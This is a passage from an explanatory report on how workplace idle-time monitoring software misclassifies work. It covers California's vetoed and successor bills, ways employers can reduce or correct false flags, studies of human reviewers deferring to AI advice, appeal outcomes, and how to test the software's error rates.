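Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He objected that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools, and pointed to the state privacy agency's new rules on automated decisions. Those rules overlap with the bill but cover fewer employers and are less strict about automated dismissals.

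The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a successor, SB 947, in early 2026. Ordinary bills from that year's session can't take effect before 1 January 2027, even if the governor signs them. A Californian office worker dismissed over an idle-time score in December 2026 would therefore have no state law of this kind to rely on.

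## Can the errors be prevented or corrected?

Legal claims mostly help workers after they have lost pay or a job. Employers can prevent some errors earlier by changing the software's settings or adding other data, and they can correct others by asking the worker what she was doing. No published trial appears to have measured how much any of these remedies reduces false positives in productivity monitoring. The evidence comes mostly from how the products work and from experiments on similar decisions, such as hiring.

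| Remedy | Error or harm it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle threshold set by role | Pauses for reading and thinking | Vendors' advice, without error rates | More real breaks count as work |
| Calendar and call data | Meetings and calls away from the keyboard | Product documentation, without error rates | Exposes contacts and private events |
| Prompts | Gaps that only the worker can explain | None on accuracy | Interruptions, and a burden of proof on the worker |
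| Worker access to the log | Technical faults and wrong labels | None on accuracy | Workers' time |
| Team-level reports only | Penalties for individuals | No direct test | Hides who needs help or isn't working |
| Human review | Flags with an innocent explanation | Experiments with mixed results | Managers' time and biases |
| Appeals | Wrong penalties | Figures for ride-hailing drivers | Delay |
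| Ban on use for pay or discipline | Harm from any wrong flag | No direct test | Real abuse is harder to find |

### Better settings

The simplest remedy is a longer idle threshold for jobs with long pauses. In *How to Fix Idle Time False Positives*, Kodnani, a co-founder of the monitoring company Flowace, recommends five minutes for jobs with constant typing, ten for general office work, and fifteen to twenty for senior or creative staff. He says that adjusting the threshold often reduces false reports drastically, but gives no figures.

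He also advises employers to shorten the threshold if the software records almost no idle time. This assumes that workers are sometimes idle. If a team works all day, an employer following this advice would keep shortening the threshold until the software flagged people who were reading.

A job title is a crude guide because the same accountant may type all Monday and read all Tuesday. Intelogos uses a separate threshold for communication tools, which is more precise, and suggests up to 60 minutes for teams with long meetings. A 60-minute threshold would protect someone listening quietly to a 50-minute call, but it would also count someone as working if they opened a chat program and left for 50 minutes.

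### Calendar data

When a computer is inactive, ActivTrak can check the worker's calendar for a meeting. According to ActivTrak's *Offline Meetings*, the default rules count the inactive time as a meeting if the scheduled meeting lasts no more than eight hours, the worker hasn't declined it, and at least two participants haven't declined it.

This corrects the label but not necessarily the score, because ActivTrak doesn't count offline meetings towards productive-time goals or utilization. In one of its examples, a worker spends six hours at an offsite meeting and one productive hour at the computer. On default settings, her average for the day is zero productive hours, because she was on the computer for less than the two-hour minimum. Insightful, by contrast, lets an employer mark the same kind of gap as productive and include it in utilization, according to Pavlovic's *Sync Employee Meetings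 with Insightful*.

Calendars also introduce errors. A worker who forgets to decline a meeting and goes for a walk would get credit for attending. ActivTrak warns that accepted out-of-office notices count as meetings too. But an hour that someone blocks out to read a contract alone would fail the two-participant rule, and an unplanned talk with a colleague wouldn't be on the calendar.

### Why accuracy costs privacy

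ActivTrak reads the details of a private calendar event to decide whether it qualifies as a meeting, although its log shows only "Private Meeting". Other records that could show someone was working could also expose private information. Location data could show that a builder was collecting tools, but it could also reveal a visit to a clinic. A webcam could show that an employee was reading a contract, but it could also record her home and anyone who walked past.

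Employers can limit the intrusion by collecting the least revealing record they need. To establish that a twelve-minute gap was a client call, an employer needs the time of the call and perhaps confirmation that the number belongs to a client, but not a recording. However, recording less leaves more gaps unexplained, and the employer then has to ask the worker about them or accept that it doesn't know what she was doing.

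Better analysis of existing data would avoid this choice, but early results are modest. The model in *TrustmeWatcher* used the computer activity of 17 people to predict how they would rate their own productivity, stress and other states on a scale from 0 to 6. Its typical error was about 0.88 points, compared with about 0.92 for predicting each person's usual rating. The activity data improved the predictions only slightly, and they omitted meetings and work away from the screen.

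### Asking workers to explain gaps

A prompt lets the worker, who knows what she was doing, say whether idle time was work, but the software usually assumes it wasn't unless she replies. In Hubstaff's prompt, the default choice is to discard the idle time, so someone who clicks through without reading loses it. Time Champ's default setting, described in *Idle time, alerts and marking idle time as working time by approvals*, requires a manager's approval to turn idle time into working time. Software that runs invisibly can't show a prompt, so Intelogos makes the employer choose between always counting idle time and always discarding it.

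Prompts also interrupt work. The worker in the 120-minute example would trigger eleven prompts with a three-minute threshold, or three with a five-minute threshold. Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether frequent interruptions cause more mistakes, but interruptions at a natural break in a task tend to be less disruptive. Idle-time software can't reliably identify such a break, because a worker who stops typing may have finished a task or may be concentrating on a difficult page.

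Asking the worker once at the end of the day would interrupt her less but rely more on her memory. Amazon's guidance on time off task required managers to question the worker and deliver any warning by the end of the next scheduled shift. That is better than asking a month later, though a worker might have forgotten an eleven-minute gap by the next shift.

Access to the log helps most with errors a worker can recognise, such as a mislabelled program or a lost connection. Hubstaff lets users edit their time entries and lets administrators audit idle sessions. But the worker who spent twenty minutes reading a contract would find only twenty empty minutes in the log. Neither prompts nor edits prove that someone was working, so an employer that accepts every explanation will also accept some false ones. Vendors don't appear to publish how often workers dispute idle time or how often managers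 believe them, although their software could count both.

### Keeping scores out of decisions about individuals

An employer can limit the harm without correcting the software. If managers see only team averages, they can't discipline someone for individual idle time. The averages could still show that a team regularly works late. If one member of a team of ten did nothing for an eight-hour day, the average idle time could rise by 48 minutes, but the manager couldn't tell from the report who was responsible. Very small teams need a different approach, because in a team of three, a manager who knows what two people were doing could work out the third person's figure.

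Averaging across a team doesn't correct errors that affect all its members. A department that reads a lot will still appear idle, so its manager might cut staff or push everyone to work faster.

A ban on using scores for pay or discipline would address the most serious consequences. It would work better if managers couldn't see individual scores, since a manager who sees a low one may give a worse performance rating without mentioning the score. But some people who claim hours they haven't worked would be harder to catch. An employer could make an exception when other evidence raises a specific suspicion, such as a timesheet that lists work on a file nobody has opened.

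### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

The law often relies on human review to correct automated judgements. Experiments have found that reviewers can follow bad advice closely but also reject advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. None of these experiments tested idle-time flags.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked people recruited online to screen job applicants. The analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 hiring scenarios. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two of the four qualified candidates were White, and the other two were Black, Hispanic or Asian. Without AI advice, or with advice that favoured neither group, people chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates.

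Biased advice from a simulated AI changed people's choices. When the AI recommended only one group for high-status jobs, people favoured that group about 90% of the time. When it favoured White candidates for those jobs 74% of the time, people did so 75% of the time. Hiring experience made no clear difference, and even participants who called the advice poor were influenced by some of it.

The qualified candidates were about equally good, so nothing in their applications contradicted the AI. The result is therefore a weak test of whether people would reject plainly wrong advice. But a manager who sees an idle flag and no other evidence is in much the same position as these participants.

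Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, found much less deference to AI advice among 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants in twelve rounds, and their pay depended on how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task. Some worked alone, while others had advice from an AI that used gender and nationality or from one that ignored both.

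Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. They followed the discriminatory AI, which favoured men, as readily as the fair one. Its advice shifted their choices from slightly favouring women, as they had on their own, to slightly favouring men. In interviews, some asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether its decisions had been right.

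The closest study to productivity scoring is an experiment on performance ratings by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys, described in UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* They asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee with the help of an algorithm. About 60% used the algorithm's rating when it was high, but only 42% did when it was low. Managers' reluctance to use low ratings was linked to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, not to doubts about the algorithm.

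Letting managers adjust the final score made no difference, but letting them change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback raised the use of low ratings to 63%. That is an improvement only if the low ratings are right. A manager who feels she understands a score may also be more willing to accept a wrong one.

Leniency reduces the number of wrong penalties without making the remaining flags more reliable. In the hypothetical company of 1,000 workers, the software flagged 40 people correctly and 95 wrongly. If managers upheld 42% of the flags regardless of the facts, about 17 correct flags and 40 wrong ones would remain, so 30% would still be right. If managers instead looked for evidence, and cleared 80% of the people who had been working and 10% of those who had not, 36 correct flags and 19 wrong ones would remain, so 65% would be right.

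Letting managers overrule software doesn't always lead to better decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, describes a study of 15 service companies in which hires tended to be worse when managers overruled the software more often. More accurate software can also make reviewers less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes research in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a better one.

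Human review is most likely to help when the manager has evidence the software lacked, such as the finished work or the worker's own account. An employer could ask managers to record their view of this evidence before they see the software's score. It could also test managers by mixing in false flags, taken from periods when an observer had confirmed that the person was working. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends checking whether reviewers defer to the software more for some groups than for others.

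### How often appeals succeed

No employer appears to have published how often appeals against idle-time flags succeed. Amazon's guidance let eligible workers appeal some disciplinary decisions to the site leader or to a panel made up mostly of fellow workers. Workers needed at least 90 days' service to be eligible, and agency staff couldn't appeal.

The available figures concern ride-hailing drivers whose accounts Uber or Lyft had closed, and they conflict. The Independent Drivers Guild, a New York organisation partly funded by Uber, says it won reinstatement for more than 4,000 drivers in a year, or 90% of the cases opened. But *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) describes a survey in which 95% of the 154 Uber drivers who had appealed remained locked out.

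The difference is probably partly due to who was counted. The guild counted cases that entered its process, while drivers who quickly got their accounts back had little reason to answer a survey about losing them. Uber and Lyft dispute the survey's findings, and the guild suggested that some responses were fraudulent.

Appeal results can also suggest who is wrongly penalised. In *Deactivation with and without Representation*, Schwartz, Weber and Brown (2023) studied arbitration for deactivated rideshare drivers in Seattle. The Columbian's *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* reports that drivers of colour got their accounts back at a higher rate than white drivers. The researchers took this as a sign that the companies had deactivated drivers of colour more often over problems that could be resolved. Lyft objected that the study covered only cases at the arbitration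 centre, not reviews requested in other ways.

These disputes often concern safety or fraud, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often appeals over idle-time software would succeed. But any appeal takes time, and a worker who loses pay while she waits is penalized even if she wins. An employer could avoid this by waiting until the appeal is over before docking any pay.

### Testing the software before using its scores

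An employer can measure for itself how often the software flags work as unproductive. The employer would randomly select working days from each job and, with workers' consent, from groups whose work the software might misclassify, such as people who use dictation. It would divide those days into short periods, such as fifteen minutes. The worker and an independent observer would each label every period as work, a break or uncertain, without seeing how the software classified it. The software's false-positive rate is the share it flagged among the periods that both people labelled as work.

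The labels need a clear definition of work, including whether waiting for a delivery or for an AI agent counts. Experts can disagree badly even about important judgements. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of clinical AI, ten annotators judged whether each of 50 decisions contained an error. Their agreement was 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Whether someone was working should often be easier to judge, but an employer should first run a small trial to check that people agree on the labels. It should also report uncertain periods separately rather than assume they were breaks.

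A false-positive rate measured on a small sample is very uncertain. If the software flags 10 of 100 periods when people were working, the measured rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 18%. Ten or more false flags would have only about a 2.5% chance of occurring if the true rate were 5%, and ten or fewer would be about as unlikely if it were 18%.

| Working periods labelled | False flags | 95% interval for the false-positive rate |
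|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1% to 32% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% to 18% |
| 400 | 40 | 7% to 13% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8% to 12% |

Each group needs its own sample. If the true rates were 10% for one group and 20% for another, the employer would need about 200 working periods from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For fifteen-minute periods, that means 100 hours of observation in total.

These calculations assume that the periods are independent, but periods from the same person tend to resemble each other. For example, if the employer took ten periods from each of ten people and the correlation between one person's periods was 0.3, the 100 periods would be about as informative as 27 independent ones. Observing many people briefly is therefore better than observing a few people for days.

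The test also has to measure errors in the score the employer acts on. A false-positive rate for fifteen-minute periods doesn't show how often a monthly score wrongly puts someone below a target. An employer that acts on monthly scores should observe people on several days spread over the month and compare the working time estimated from those observations with the score. People may work differently with an observer beside them, for example by typing more and reading less.

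The employer should set an acceptable error rate before it sees the results, and repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the software or an administrator changes a threshold or label. If it kept the raw activity data from the test, it could run a new version on the same periods without observing anyone again, but it would have to justify keeping those data. It should also collect new samples when the work changes.

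### Measuring finished work instead

Employers can count finished work instead of assuming that a worker is idle when the keyboard is still. An employer that counts settled claims, for example, doesn't need to know whether the clerk read the documents on paper, dictated her notes or used an AI agent. It can also do without most activity data, so the measure can be more relevant and less intrusive.

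Such counts can be unfair when some tasks are harder than others. One clerk might settle 28 simple claims in seven hours while another settles seven complicated ones. If simple claims normally take 15 minutes and complicated ones an hour, both clerks have done seven hours' worth of claims. Weighting the claims by their usual time would correct the comparison, but someone has to set the weights. Allina's system also used weighted points for its chaplains, and it still rewarded short visits to sleeping patients.

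Individual counts also miss teamwork, such as a clerk's help for new colleagues. Counting the whole team's output would include some of the benefit of that help, but it would also let one person do less and leave more work to the others.

Workers may also neglect quality, particularly if they expect software to judge it. In an online experiment reported in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), people did a real work task knowing whether a human or an AI would evaluate it. Those with an AI evaluator produced more, but their work was lower in quality than that of people who produced the same amount for a human evaluator. They also used more outside tools, including AI, though this didn't appear to explain the difference.

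An employer can check quality by examining a random sample of finished work and counting the mistakes customers find later. These checks take skilled people's time, and some faults appear only after months. A count may also be unfair to a disabled worker whose duties differ from her colleagues', as the New Jersey package counter's case suggests. Where output varies too much to count, as a lawyer's or hospice chaplain's does, a manager can agree on a few results in advance and then look at the work itself.
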